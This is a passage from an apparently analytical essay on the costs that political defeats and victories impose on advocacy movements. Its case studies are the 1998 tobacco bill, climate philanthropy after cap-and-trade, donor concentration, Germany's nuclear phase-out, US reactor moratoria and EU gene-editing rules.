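McCain's other defeated bill, on tobacco, grew out of secret talks. On April 3, 1997, the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds met state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a hotel in Crystal City, Virginia. According to Shatenstein, in *Smoke in their eyes*, Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids was the only person there from the public-health movement. In June the negotiators announced a settlement in which the companies would accept FDA regulation and limits on advertising in return for some protection from lawsuits.

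The settlement split the movement. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes two groups of opponents. One followed Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, who thought the settlement was an industry trick. His allies wanted to bankrupt the companies and preferred to work through states and cities because they expected Washington to weaken any reform. The other group included the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA head David Kessler, who were willing to work through Congress but kept asking for tougher terms. Protesters outside Myers's office handed out "wanted" posters with his picture and falsely suggested that his organization expected to make millions from running the settlement funds.

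Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who trained activists, told this story in a 2001 book. He concluded that the movement's own leaders dealt the "killing blows" to the McCain bill, Publishers Weekly reports. The book is partly a defense of Myers. Pertschuk admits that Myers left important advocates uninformed, but Shatenstein objects that the book gives too little weight to Myers's decision to attend the first meeting without telling his allies. Many of those allies never trusted Myers again, and they formed rival coalitions called ENACT and Save Lives, Not Tobacco.

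According to Pertschuk, the companies withdrew because they had less and less reason to support the bill as Congress raised the price and reduced their legal protection. But the movement was only partly responsible for those terms. An early version of the bill would have capped the companies' payments to people who sued them at $6.5 billion a year, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459*. On May 21, 1998, after the companies had withdrawn, senators refused by 61 to 37 to set aside an amendment to the liability terms, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 443*. Even a united movement would have had to persuade the Senate to protect cigarette makers from lawsuits.

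The split also doesn't explain very well why the bill fell three votes short of ending debate. ENACT still supported the bill on June 12, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *ENACT Coalition Calls On Congress To Push For Restoration Of Public Health* (1998), even though two amendments had diverted nearly all of the bill's money for reducing smoking. California Healthline's *TOBACCO* reports that only two Democrats voted against ending debate, Wendell Ford of Kentucky and Charles Robb of Virginia, both from tobacco states.

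The bill's fate therefore depended on Republicans. Time's *Up in Smoke* describes Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky persuading the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that the party could safely kill it. McConnell argued that defending tobacco would help in close races in Kentucky and North Carolina, and that the industry had promised to run advertisements defending Republican senators. Lott said that after almost 80 hours of debate the Senate needed to move on, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* (1998).

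The split reduced the movement's access, because a senator who wanted to please the health groups could not tell what they wanted. The split itself is not a backlash cost, though, because it was a quarrel inside the movement and not countermobilization. The loss of access does not seem to have lasted much more than a decade. Myers went on to lead the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which was central to the successful push for the 2009 law.

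McCain did not suffer much either. He easily won re-election in November 1998 and beat George W. Bush in the 2000 New Hampshire Republican primary. Republican voters could have punished him for proposing a large tobacco tax, but they did not treat tobacco as a test of loyalty.

### FDA authority, lost in court and won in Congress

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over tobacco without waiting for Congress, arguing that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes fell under the existing law, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, but Congress had passed six laws since 1965 on the assumption that they would stay on sale.

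The ruling meant health campaigners could no longer seek tobacco regulation through the FDA, but the 1998 defeat of the McCain bill did not cause it. The lawsuit began before the bill, and the majority said it was not relying on Congress's failure to pass bills that would have given the FDA authority over tobacco. The defeat did make the ruling more damaging, because the bill would have given the FDA that authority two years earlier.

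In July 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 to give the FDA authority over tobacco. Its sponsors had attached the measure to a plan to pay tobacco farmers for giving up their government quotas, which won over senators from tobacco states. House negotiators kept the payments but dropped the FDA measure. The House passed its own FDA bill in 2008, by 326 to 102, but the Bush administration threatened a veto. The FDA did not gain the authority until 2009, five years after the Senate had voted for it.

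The 2009 law gave the companies no new protection from lawsuits, which was what Glantz's side had wanted all along. The movement got better terms by waiting, but the country went eleven years without federal regulation of cigarettes, while smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Nobody knows how many of those deaths the 1998 bill would have prevented, so we can't say whether the wait was worth it.

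### State bans on local smoking rules

Tobacco companies had more success in taking decisions away from local governments. City councils were restricting indoor smoking, often before their states did, and local politicians were more responsive to residents than to tobacco lobbyists. According to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025), the industry began pressing states in 1985 for preemption laws, which override local rules, and the number of states with such laws rose sharply in the 1990s. Local victories provoked this push for preemption, which hurt health campaigners and nonsmoking workers.

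The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts the states that stop local governments from adopting stricter smoking rules for government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants, a practice called preemption. The count was 18 in 1998 and 19 at the end of 2004. Lineberger, O'Connor and colleagues found that Delaware repealed its law in that period, while New Hampshire and Oregon joined the count with preemption for restaurants. The count fell to 12 by the end of 2009, according to CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws in Government Work Sites*. Six states ended preemption in all three settings, and Louisiana and Mississippi ended it in the only setting where they had it, while a court ruling added Washington State to the count.

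The number of states with preemption stopped falling. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* uses a narrower count, of states that preempted local rules for workplaces. That count fell from 16 in 1999 to 11 after 2009, and all 11 states kept their laws through 2021. From 1999 to 2021, preemption had a half-life of about 40 years. At the earlier rate, the half-life would have been about seven and a half years, and only about four of the 12 states would still have had preemption at the end of 2021.

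Neither number is a good forecast, because preemption did not decline by a constant proportion. Some states repealed it within a few years, and the others seem to be stuck with it. Tennessee, which barred local smoking rules in 1994, made a partial exception in 2022 for venues that admit only adults, according to NACCHO's *What is preemption?*. By the count of the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation, about a fifth of Americans live in states that block local rules and have no full statewide ban on indoor smoking.

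Most of the repeals came after campaigners had made progress at the state level. Seven legislatures repealed preemption in at least one setting between 2005 and 2009, six of them while passing statewide smoking restrictions. In Illinois, the exception, only two localities had passed workplace rules while the state preempted them, and 27 did so after the repeal, so local officials had still been willing to act.

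States did much less to restore other local powers. The CDC found that the number of states barring local rules on tobacco advertising or on sales to young people did not fall between the end of 2000 and the end of 2010. Voters could see what secondhand smoke did in a restaurant, and they may have cared less about who regulated shop displays.

Campaigners for GM food labels still cannot win them through state legislatures, because the 2016 federal law that overrode Vermont's label stops states from requiring their own. In the nuclear fight, reactor builders lost access. Most of the states that have lifted their limits on new plants did so in about the last ten years, so here too a fairly quick recovery followed a long period with little change.

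### What the gaps of eleven and twelve years measure

The tobacco-control movement waited 11 years from the Senate's vote in June 1998 to the FDA law. The climate movement waited 12 years from Reid's decision to give up in July 2010 to the Inflation Reduction Act. These similar waits are not enough to show that a movement loses access for about a decade after a big defeat.

But we can't estimate a half-life from two waiting times, because we would need to measure the same harm at several dates, and the gap between two laws shows only when some bill got enough votes. The waiting times also depend on which events we count. Tobacco campaigners waited six years if the 2004 Senate vote shows that they had regained access, and the climate movement waited ten and a half years if the hydrofluorocarbon law counts as major. Both movements eventually got a law, so including movements that are still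 waiting would make the typical gap longer.

The two gaps may be similar mainly because of the timing of elections. Both laws passed when Democrats, the movement's main party, held the presidency, the House and the Senate. After June 1998, they next held all three in January 2009. After losing the House in the 2010 elections, they next held all three in January 2021. Most of each gap had passed by those dates.

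The number of Republican senators who supported each measure is a better guide to access. The table's minimums assume that every Democrat and independent voted in favor.

| Measure | Republican senators in favor |
|---|---|
| McCain tobacco bill, 1998 | 14 of 55 |
| FDA authority with payments to farmers, 2004 | at least 29 of 51 |
| FDA tobacco law, 2009 | at least 20 of 40 |
| Cap-and-trade bill, 2008 | 7 of 49 |
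| Senate climate bill, 2010 (never reached a vote) | 0 of 41 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 0 of 50 |

Within six years, tobacco campaigners had more access to Republicans than before their defeat. Climate campaigners had regained none of their access after twelve years, at least for their main bills. The time between laws is almost the same in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

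The political scientist Martha Derthick traces Congress's long reluctance to act on tobacco to regional differences. In 2000, for example, the cigarette tax was 2.5 cents a pack in Virginia and $1.11 in New York. This regional divide meant campaigners could win over a senator from a tobacco state by paying his farmers. Climate campaigners had nothing similar to offer a senator who feared a primary challenge, because the voters he feared objected to any compromise with Democrats.

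The kind of access a movement regains also affects how long its law lasts. Congress has never repealed the FDA's authority over tobacco, even though control of the government has changed parties several times since 2009. The Trump administration removed the head of the FDA's tobacco center and laid off some of its staff in 2025, but a later president can fill those jobs again without asking Congress. To restore the energy credits, Democrats will have to win the presidency and both houses of Congress, and a Republican majority of the same size could repeal the credits again.

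## Donor retreat after a defeat

A movement that wants to try again after a defeat has to keep paying researchers, lawyers and organizers for years. A few large foundations provided much of that money in climate and tobacco campaigns, and a foundation has reason to wonder after a defeat whether it wasted its grants.

After a defeat, a foundation might give less to the cause. It might give the same amount but fund different work, such as state campaigns instead of federal ones. Or it might leave because its new president prefers another cause, which could also have happened after a victory. A group that loses its grant can't easily tell which of these happened. Only the first is donor retreat, and it is a backlash cost only if opponents helped to cause it. To tell the cases apart, we need the field's total funding, the dates of the changes, and some idea of where the money went instead.

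### Where the climate money went

Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, sorted 2,502 grants that 19 large foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States from 2011 to 2015. The grants totaled $556.7 million.

| Purpose | Amount ($ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and mobilizing the public | 151.5 | 27.2 |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25.2 |
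| Other work on cutting emissions and adapting to warming | 91.4 | 16.4 |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13.0 |
| Limiting fossil fuels | 69.4 | 12.5 |
| Cleaner transport | 21.0 | 3.8 |
| Other low-carbon energy, mostly cleaner natural gas | 10.5 | 1.9 |

Donors almost completely abandoned the policy that had lost. Two grants promoted cap and trade and two promoted a carbon tax or price, totaling about $740,000, or 0.13 percent of the grant money. Donors spent 57 times as much on opposing coal. Most of that came from Michael Bloomberg's foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, which together gave the Sierra Club $35 million to help close coal plants. Another $18.7 million went to greener cities and regional economies, and $17.3 million to local preparations for floods and other effects of warming.

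The donors still gave a quarter of the money to renewable energy and efficiency, which they had favored since the 1990s. Two-thirds of the total went to national work, so the move towards states and cities was only partial. Critics of the cap-and-trade campaign had asked for grassroots organizing, and the foundations spent $23.3 million on mobilizing people about climate change. But MacArthur gave $10 million of that to the Nature Conservancy, and the Hewlett Foundation gave $8 million to a joint project of the big environmental groups.

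By Nisbet's figures, 20 organizations received $230.4 million, or 41 percent of all the money, though he writes that they received more than half. In an earlier review of grants from 2008 to 2011, he found that 25 groups had received more than half, so donors may have spread their money a little more widely after the defeat. But the two reviews cover different foundations, which could explain the difference.

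The movement was weakest among Republicans, and almost none in Congress would support a carbon limit in those years. Yet the foundations' grants for reaching conservatives and Republicans came to only about $2 million, or 0.4 percent of the total. Nisbet also suspects that some of the new campaigns, against pipelines and gas drilling, deepened the partisan split by giving Republican donors and activists something to rally against. If he is right, donors who moved their money after one backlash may have helped provoke another. His suspicion is hard to test, and the 19 foundations gave only $155,000 specifically to oppose pipelines such as Keystone XL, the best-known target.

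These figures show where the money went, but not whether giving fell. Nisbet combines all five years, and his records for five of the foundations cover only some of those years.

### The shrinking of ClimateWorks

ClimateWorks did lose a lot of money. The Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations created it in 2008 to pass their money on to other groups, and pledged more than $1 billion over five years. Inside Philanthropy's *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) describes how ClimateWorks planned its grants with the consulting firm McKinsey, at a cost of nearly $45 million. The two divided the world into six regions and five economic sectors, and estimated the possible carbon savings in each of the 30 combinations.

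ClimateWorks then invested heavily in the American cap-and-trade bill and in a global agreement at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, but got neither. Gayle Peterson, who wrote a case study of its early years for Hewlett and Packard, called it "a billion-dollar bet that went bust".

The original pledge was about $200 million a year. From 2011 to 2015, by Nisbet's count, seven foundations gave ClimateWorks $428.4 million, or about $86 million a year. From 2016 until 2020, ClimateWorks spent between $76 million and $94 million a year. Its budget therefore seems to have fallen by more than half and remained at about that level for the rest of the decade.

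This was probably only partly a backlash cost. Peterson's study found that ClimateWorks lacked a clear structure, took criticism badly and failed to attract other donors. These faults would have caused trouble even if the Senate had passed the bill. The failure in Copenhagen also had causes outside American politics. The Senate defeat probably made the founders reconsider sooner, but we can't say how much sooner.

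The founders kept ClimateWorks open. Charlotte Pera took over as its president in 2012, and that November about 20 people from the three founding foundations met to plan what to do next. The meeting grew into a regular gathering of donors, with members from about 20 institutions by 2020. ClimateWorks began tracking who funded what and looked for work that nobody else was funding. By then only 12 percent of its funding supported work in the United States. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022), ClimateWorks was still the most influential voice in climate philanthropy.

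### Whether total climate giving fell

Money that left ClimateWorks could still reach climate groups, so total giving to the field is a better measure of donor retreat. Foundations gave about $210 million to climate and energy work in 2007. The ClimateWorks pledge roughly doubled annual giving, which implies about $400 million a year before the defeat. ClimateWorks estimates that foundations gave $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion worldwide in 2019, double the 2015 figure. This implies that they gave $800 million to $900 million in 2015, about twice the level before the defeat.

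Nobody seems to have published comparable totals for 2009 to 2014, so giving could have dropped sharply in 2011 and recovered by 2015. But it can't have stayed down for long unless it then grew extremely fast.

Giving could also have grown more slowly than it would have without the defeat. On these rough figures, it rose by about 11 percent a year from 2008 to 2015 and about 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. *Design to Win*, the 2007 report that led to ClimateWorks, is a better guide to what donors intended before the defeat. It urged foundations to raise their giving to more than $600 million a year within a decade, and they had passed that amount by 2015.

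The available evidence suggests that donors did not retreat from American politics, although the totals alone can't show this because they include money spent in Europe and Asia. Hewlett and Packard, which had been among the largest backers of cap and trade, gave increasing support to organizing local communities after 2009 (Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?*, 2020). New money included an estimated $164 million that Bloomberg spent on campaigns against coal plants between 2011 and 2017, and about $150 million that the billionaire Tom Steyer spent on getting climate voters to the polls for Democrats. In 2018, with a hostile president in office, 29 foundations pledged $4 billion over five years (Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*).

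The losses therefore fell on groups tied to a carbon price and on the ClimateWorks staff. The movement as a whole had more money five years after its defeat than before it.

### Climate donors since 2025

The clearest recent cut came in March 2025, when Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organization, laid off its American policy team and its staff in Europe. Gates continued to invest in clean energy companies even as he cut back on policy advocacy. In an essay that October, he argued that climate change would not end civilization and that donors should judge their work by how much it improves lives, especially in poor countries. The layoffs came before Congress cut back the energy credits in July 2025, so they can't have been a reaction to that defeat, but they may have been a reaction to the 2024 election, which left climate advocates with few allies in Washington.

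Bloomberg, by contrast, said in January 2025 that his foundation and other donors would cover the American share of the UN climate secretariat's budget, after President Trump again ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. Some of that money replaces government funding, so that part doesn't add to the movement's earlier funding.

ClimateWorks estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $9 billion and $16 billion to limit climate change in 2023. That is far above the 2019 figure for foundations alone because much of it came from individuals. Losing even a large donor would now reduce the total only slightly, though it may matter a great deal to the few groups that specialize in federal policy. There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, so it is too early to tell whether donors have retreated because of the second Trump presidency, as they did not after the 2010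 defeat.

### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation leaves tobacco control

Tobacco control lost its largest private donor in the 2000s, and at first sight this looks like donor retreat. Between 1991 and 2009 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, spent nearly $700 million on reducing smoking. This comes from Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft history that relies mostly on the foundation's own evaluations. (Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is itself a large donor to AI safety.)

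The timing of the foundation's grants doesn't suggest a retreat. It gave $20 million in 1996 to start the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, which Matthew Myers represented at the settlement talks. The Senate killed the McCain bill in June 1998, and many of Myers's allies blamed him. In 1999 the foundation gave his organization another $50 million, which in 2005 was still its largest grant to a single recipient, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005). In 2000 it increased its funding for SmokeLess States, which paid for anti-smoking coalitions across the country.

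The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began to leave tobacco control only in 2003, when its new president, Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, decided to wind down the tobacco programs and concentrate on obesity. Her predecessor, Steven Schroeder, had made tobacco a priority soon after he took over in 1990. In both cases, a new president seems to have chosen a new cause.

Industry hostility is an unlikely reason for the foundation's exit. Tobacco companies treated the foundation as an enemy and opposed anti-smoking commercials that it paid for in 1994, but it made its biggest tobacco grants after that. The account of the commercials comes from SourceWatch's *Robert Wood Johnson Foundation*, a wiki article and so a weak source.

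Opponents had more success against public money. Ibrahim and Glantz (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Tobacco Control Media Campaigns, 1967–2006*, studied anti-smoking advertising in six states and at the American Legacy Foundation, which the 1998 settlement created. They found that tobacco companies tried to prevent these campaigns and to restrict the ones that went ahead. Lobbyists can press a legislature to cut a state's advertising budget, but a foundation with an endowment doesn't have to answer to them, which may be why the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation could increase its giving after a defeat.

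### What happened to the tobacco coalitions

Whatever its reason, the foundation's withdrawal hurt Myers's organization, by then called the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The foundation had been paying $10 million of the Campaign's $15 million annual budget. Its next grant was $14 million over three years, less than half as much per year. The Campaign's executive director, William Corr, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had never had much of a fundraising department because it hadn't needed one. He denied that it was now building one because of the foundation's new interest in obesity, though he had good reason to be polite about the Campaign's largest donor.

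The state coalitions had fewer other sources of funding. According to the National Academies, SmokeLess States was the only program that funded coalitions led from outside state health departments. It ended in June 2004, after spending between $88 million and $104 million, depending on the account. Its replacement provided about $12 million to groups in 33 states and focused on communities that earlier campaigns had neglected. Open Philanthropy reports that the foundation's 2011 retrospective found that the coalitions tended to fade away once the money ran out.

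The laws they had worked for lasted, and more followed. By the program office's count, strong workplace smoking restrictions covered close to 30 percent of Americans in May 2004. By 2009, workplace smoking bans covered 57 percent. The two counts may define a ban differently, but the upward trend is clear enough. Most of the state preemption repeals in this period came after SmokeLess States closed, and Congress passed the FDA law five years after the closure.

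Smoking stopped falling between 2004 and 2009, but the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's exit may not be the cause. Smoking had also leveled off in the early 1990s, and state governments were neglecting prevention around the time the foundation left. They collected $203.5 billion in tobacco taxes and settlement money over ten years and spent $6.5 billion of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the foundation's *A Decade of Broken Promises* (2008). Even so, the states spent about $650 million a year, compared with the foundation's average of less than $40 million.

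So the foundation provided a small share of all spending on tobacco control but a very large share of the money for independent advocacy. How much its grants achieved is uncertain. Evaluators the foundation hired concluded that nobody could separate its results from those of its partners (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011)).

The exit was not permanent either. In 2013 the foundation started a three-year project with its old grantee, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2013). It later adopted a ten-year tobacco strategy aimed at the groups that smoking harms most, which CCHE's *RWJF catalyzes progress toward a more equitable commercial tobacco control movement* (2025) assessed at its midpoint. About ten years passed between the decision to leave and the 2013 project. That gap measures how long a foundation's priorities last, so it can't be used to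 estimate how quickly a backlash cost fades.

### Money for nuclear and GM food campaigns

Donors' caution about nuclear power affected its supporters more than its opponents. Of the 2,502 grants in Nisbet's review, none promoted nuclear energy, while the Park Foundation gave $175,000 to groups opposing nuclear plants. Stigma from the 1970s may partly explain this, but many climate donors also believed renewables would be cheaper.

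A few donors did support pro-nuclear groups. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* names the Pritzker Innovation Fund and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which gave millions to the Breakthrough Institute. Nathan Cummings also helped pay for the review by Nisbet, who urges donors to reconsider nuclear power, though he reports that the foundation had no say in the research. Hewlett began funding a group that works on advanced nuclear power in or after 2016, and in 2018, almost forty years after Three Mile Island, MacArthur said that it would support nuclear work too.

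These grants were made long after the main nuclear fights, so we can't use them to learn whether donors stopped funding antinuclear groups that lost a referendum or failed to stop a reactor in the 1970s.

Supporters of GM food labels lost four statewide votes in three years, so campaign finance reports provide a direct test of whether donors retreat after a defeat. Supporters raised roughly $8 million to $9 million for each of three campaigns, in California in 2012, Washington State in 2013 and Oregon in 2014. Oregon has about a tenth of California's population, so they raised far more per voter there, two years after their first defeat. They had far less money for the fourth campaign, in Colorado, which they lost on the same day as Oregon. Dr. Bronner's, a soap company, was among the largest donors in each of the three expensive campaigns. Companies that sell organic food or natural products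 believed in labels but also had a commercial interest in them, which a defeat doesn't remove. Foundations may be less persistent. The reports also don't cover money raised for work between elections.

### What one donor's exit does to the total

A donor's exit, whether or not backlash caused it, does more damage in a field that depends on a few large donors, as AI safety does. If a donor who provides a share s of the money leaves, the other donors have to increase their giving by a fraction s / (1 − s) to make up the loss.

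| Who leaves | Share of the money (%) | Increase needed from everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One of 100 equal donors | 1 | 1 |
| An average top-ten climate foundation | 5 | 5 |
| The largest of Nisbet's 19 foundations | 17 | 21 |
| Robert Wood Johnson, from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids | 67 | 200 |

The second row uses an estimate from *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy* (Kavate and Harris, 2021) that the top ten foundations provided half of climate funding in recent years. The increase required from the remaining donors grows faster than the share of funding lost, so replacing one very large donor is much harder than replacing several small ones at different times.

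A field with few donors is more likely to lose much of its funding at once after a defeat, even though its expected loss is no higher. Suppose each donor has a 10 percent chance of leaving, independently of the others. The field loses 10 percent of its money on average, whether it has two equal donors or twenty. But the chance of losing at least half the money is 19 percent with two donors and less than one in 100,000 with twenty. A movement can plan for losing a tenth of its budget. If it loses half, it has to dismiss people who know the subject and the legislators, and they may have other jobs by the time the money returns.

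Donors read the same reports and hire the same advisers, however, so after a public defeat they may all decide to withdraw in the same month. Having many donors protects an organization much less if they all follow the same adviser.

Organizations that pass on other people's money can also hide how few donors there are. In Nisbet's figures, the Packard Foundation made 4 percent of the direct grants, but it also supplied 70 percent of the money that foundations gave to ClimateWorks, which in turn supplied about half of what foundations gave to the Energy Foundation, the largest grantmaker on the list. If we attribute the grants made by ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation to their funders, in proportion to what each gave, Packard's share rises to about 12 percent. A climate group with grants from Packard, ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation might have thought it had three donors, but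 one decision at Packard could have reduced all three grants.

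## Loss of credibility after a restriction wins

A movement can also lose credibility after it wins a restriction. While the rule stays in force, people may begin to notice its downsides, and opponents may blame the campaigners who demanded it. Fewer people may then listen the next time those campaigners call for caution.

Several things have to happen before a victory damages a movement's credibility. Someone has to measure the harm the restriction caused, because the people harmed often don't know it. A man with heart disease who lives near a German coal plant can't tell whether he would be healthier if a distant reactor were still running. Opponents then have to convince the public that the campaigners were responsible, rather than an accident, a court or a utility's accountants. And people have to think less of the movement as a result, instead of just changing their minds about the rule.

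### What Germany's nuclear phase-out cost

In 2000 a German government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a plan to close all the country's reactors by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the deadline into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans marched against nuclear power. Merkel's government closed eight of the 17 reactors almost at once and restored the original deadline. The last three closed in April 2023.

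In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017. They used hourly data on power plants, electricity demand, weather and fuel prices to train a machine learning model to predict each plant's hourly output. They then compared its predictions with and without the phase-out.

An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) estimates that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to Germans of about $12 billion a year. It attributes more than 70 percent of that to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life, which is nearly $8 million per death in this estimate. The later journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022),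 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, and air pollution deaths still make up most of the cost.

The harm the study found appears only when Germany's actual record is compared with what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017. With the reactors running, the new wind and solar farms would have displaced coal instead of making up for lost nuclear power. The raw figures seem to contradict the study because they leave out this comparison. They show that German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, and that the country's net exports of electricity rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours.

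That comparison assumes that Germany would have produced as much wind and solar power without the phase-out. But the Greens pushed for both renewables and the phase-out, and some of the support for renewables may have depended on the promise to close reactors. If Germany would otherwise have built fewer wind farms, the estimate is too high.

Closing reactors also lowers the risk of an accident and leaves less waste to store. Jarvis and his coauthors compared their estimate of the cost with published estimates of these benefits, and even the largest were far below $12 billion a year. The margin is narrower with a cost of €3 billion, but they still conclude in the journal version that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to justify the policy.

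It is harder to say how much the campaigners contributed to this cost. Jarvis and colleagues attribute the phase-out to both long antinuclear campaigning and the sudden fear after Fukushima. Most of the reactors would have run into the 2030s despite the protests if the accident had not happened. But after the accident, Merkel might have inspected the older reactors and restarted them if there had not been decades of protest.

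German voters took years to turn against the phase-out. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 percent of residents supported it. By April 2023, in a poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 percent called the final closures wrong and 34 percent called them right. The questions differ, but the change is too large for wording to explain. In 2022, Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany and energy prices had soared. That probably changed more minds than a study of air pollution did.

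### The end of American limits on new reactors

American legislators have gone further than German ones and repealed several old restrictions on nuclear power. Wisconsin lifted its limits on new reactors in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors again in 2023.

New Jersey's repeal in April 2026 is more surprising because the state is Democratic and its rule was one of the oldest. Under a 1970s coastal law, the state could not permit a nuclear plant until the federal government had a permanent site for radioactive waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, but political opposition stopped the project. WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities* reports that Governor Mikie Sherrill called the requirement "an outdated standard that cannot be met". The campaigners' original complaint was still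 true in 2026, because the country still had no permanent site, but legislators no longer treated it as a reason not to build.

Energy prices in New Jersey had risen nearly 78 percent in ten years, according to Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*. Sherrill argued that bills would fall only if the state had more power. In July she signed a second law, which both houses had passed unanimously, under which New Jersey will seek at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, about one large reactor's worth.

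Other Democratic governors have also turned to nuclear power. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) links the shift to rising demand for electricity and shrinking federal money for renewables. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, turned to nuclear power after the state struggled to build large renewable projects, according to Canary Media's *New York’s big new bet on nuclear energy*.

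The ADVANCE Act of 2024 passed the Senate 88 to 2 and the House 393 to 13. The law lowered the fees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges developers of advanced reactors and required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The commission approved the first construction permit for a small modular reactor, at a site in Tennessee, in September 2026 (Rowe, 2026, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*).

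### Construction costs as a rival explanation

There is a good case that financial problems, not campaigners, stopped American utilities from building reactors. If so, people can't fairly blame campaigners for the missing plants. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1975 to 1978, the years just before the accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made ten-year construction projects very expensive.

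Later experience in states without a ban supports this. Georgia never banned reactors, but two new ones at its Vogtle plant started up about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion. In South Carolina, which had no ban either, utilities abandoned two half-built reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. No utility has started building a reactor in Wisconsin or Kentucky since those states lifted their limits.

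Defenders of nuclear power reply that campaigners helped make reactors expensive. Opponents' lawsuits delayed construction while utilities paid interest on their loans, and public fear encouraged regulators to demand costly changes to half-finished plants. This is plausible for some reactors, but the campaigners' effect is hard to separate from that of the industry's own mistakes. The Vogtle project ran into trouble with unfinished designs and faulty work even though there were no large protests at the site.

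New Jersey's legislators now seem to regard cost as the main danger. Under the July 2026 law, customers pay nothing until a plant is supplying electricity and are not responsible for cost overruns, according to WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs Legislation Launching Procurement Process for New Nuclear Energy* (2026). Developers must also secure federal financing. It is unclear whether any company will build on those terms.

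In Germany, utilities had already paid for the reactors and were running them, so construction costs can't explain the closures. Campaigners there are therefore much more open to blame than campaigners in New Jersey.

### Europe's rules for GM and gene-edited crops

European campaigners against GM food won early. In June 1999, near the start of the EU's six-year halt on approving new GM crops, several governments, including those of France, Greece and Denmark, said publicly that they would block approvals until stricter rules were in place. In 2001 the EU adopted a new law on releasing GM organisms, which required companies to submit an environmental risk assessment for each crop, monitor it after approval and apply again after at most ten years. The halt ended in 2004, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved before the halt.

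The 2001 law that campaigners had won later came to cover gene editing, which hardly existed when legislators wrote it. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants changed in this way counted as GM organisms, so breeders faced the full approval process.

The European Parliament loosened the rules on gene-edited plants on June 17, 2026, by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* reports. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding will count as conventional crops, so food made from them will need no GM label. Plants with larger changes stay under the GM rules, and member states can still ban farmers from growing them. The new regulation entered into force on July 16 and will apply from 2028.

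Slovakia's government has asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the regulation, and a German organic plant breeders' association has filed a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, says nobody has shown the plants to be safe for people, but the EU's food safety authority has concluded that plants in the lightly regulated class pose no greater risks than conventionally bred ones, as Interia's *Nie wiemy, jaki to może mieć wpływ na ludzi* reports.

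### Golden Rice

The most serious accusation against opponents of GM crops concerns Golden Rice. Scientists developed the rice around 2000 to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind every year from lack of vitamin A, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

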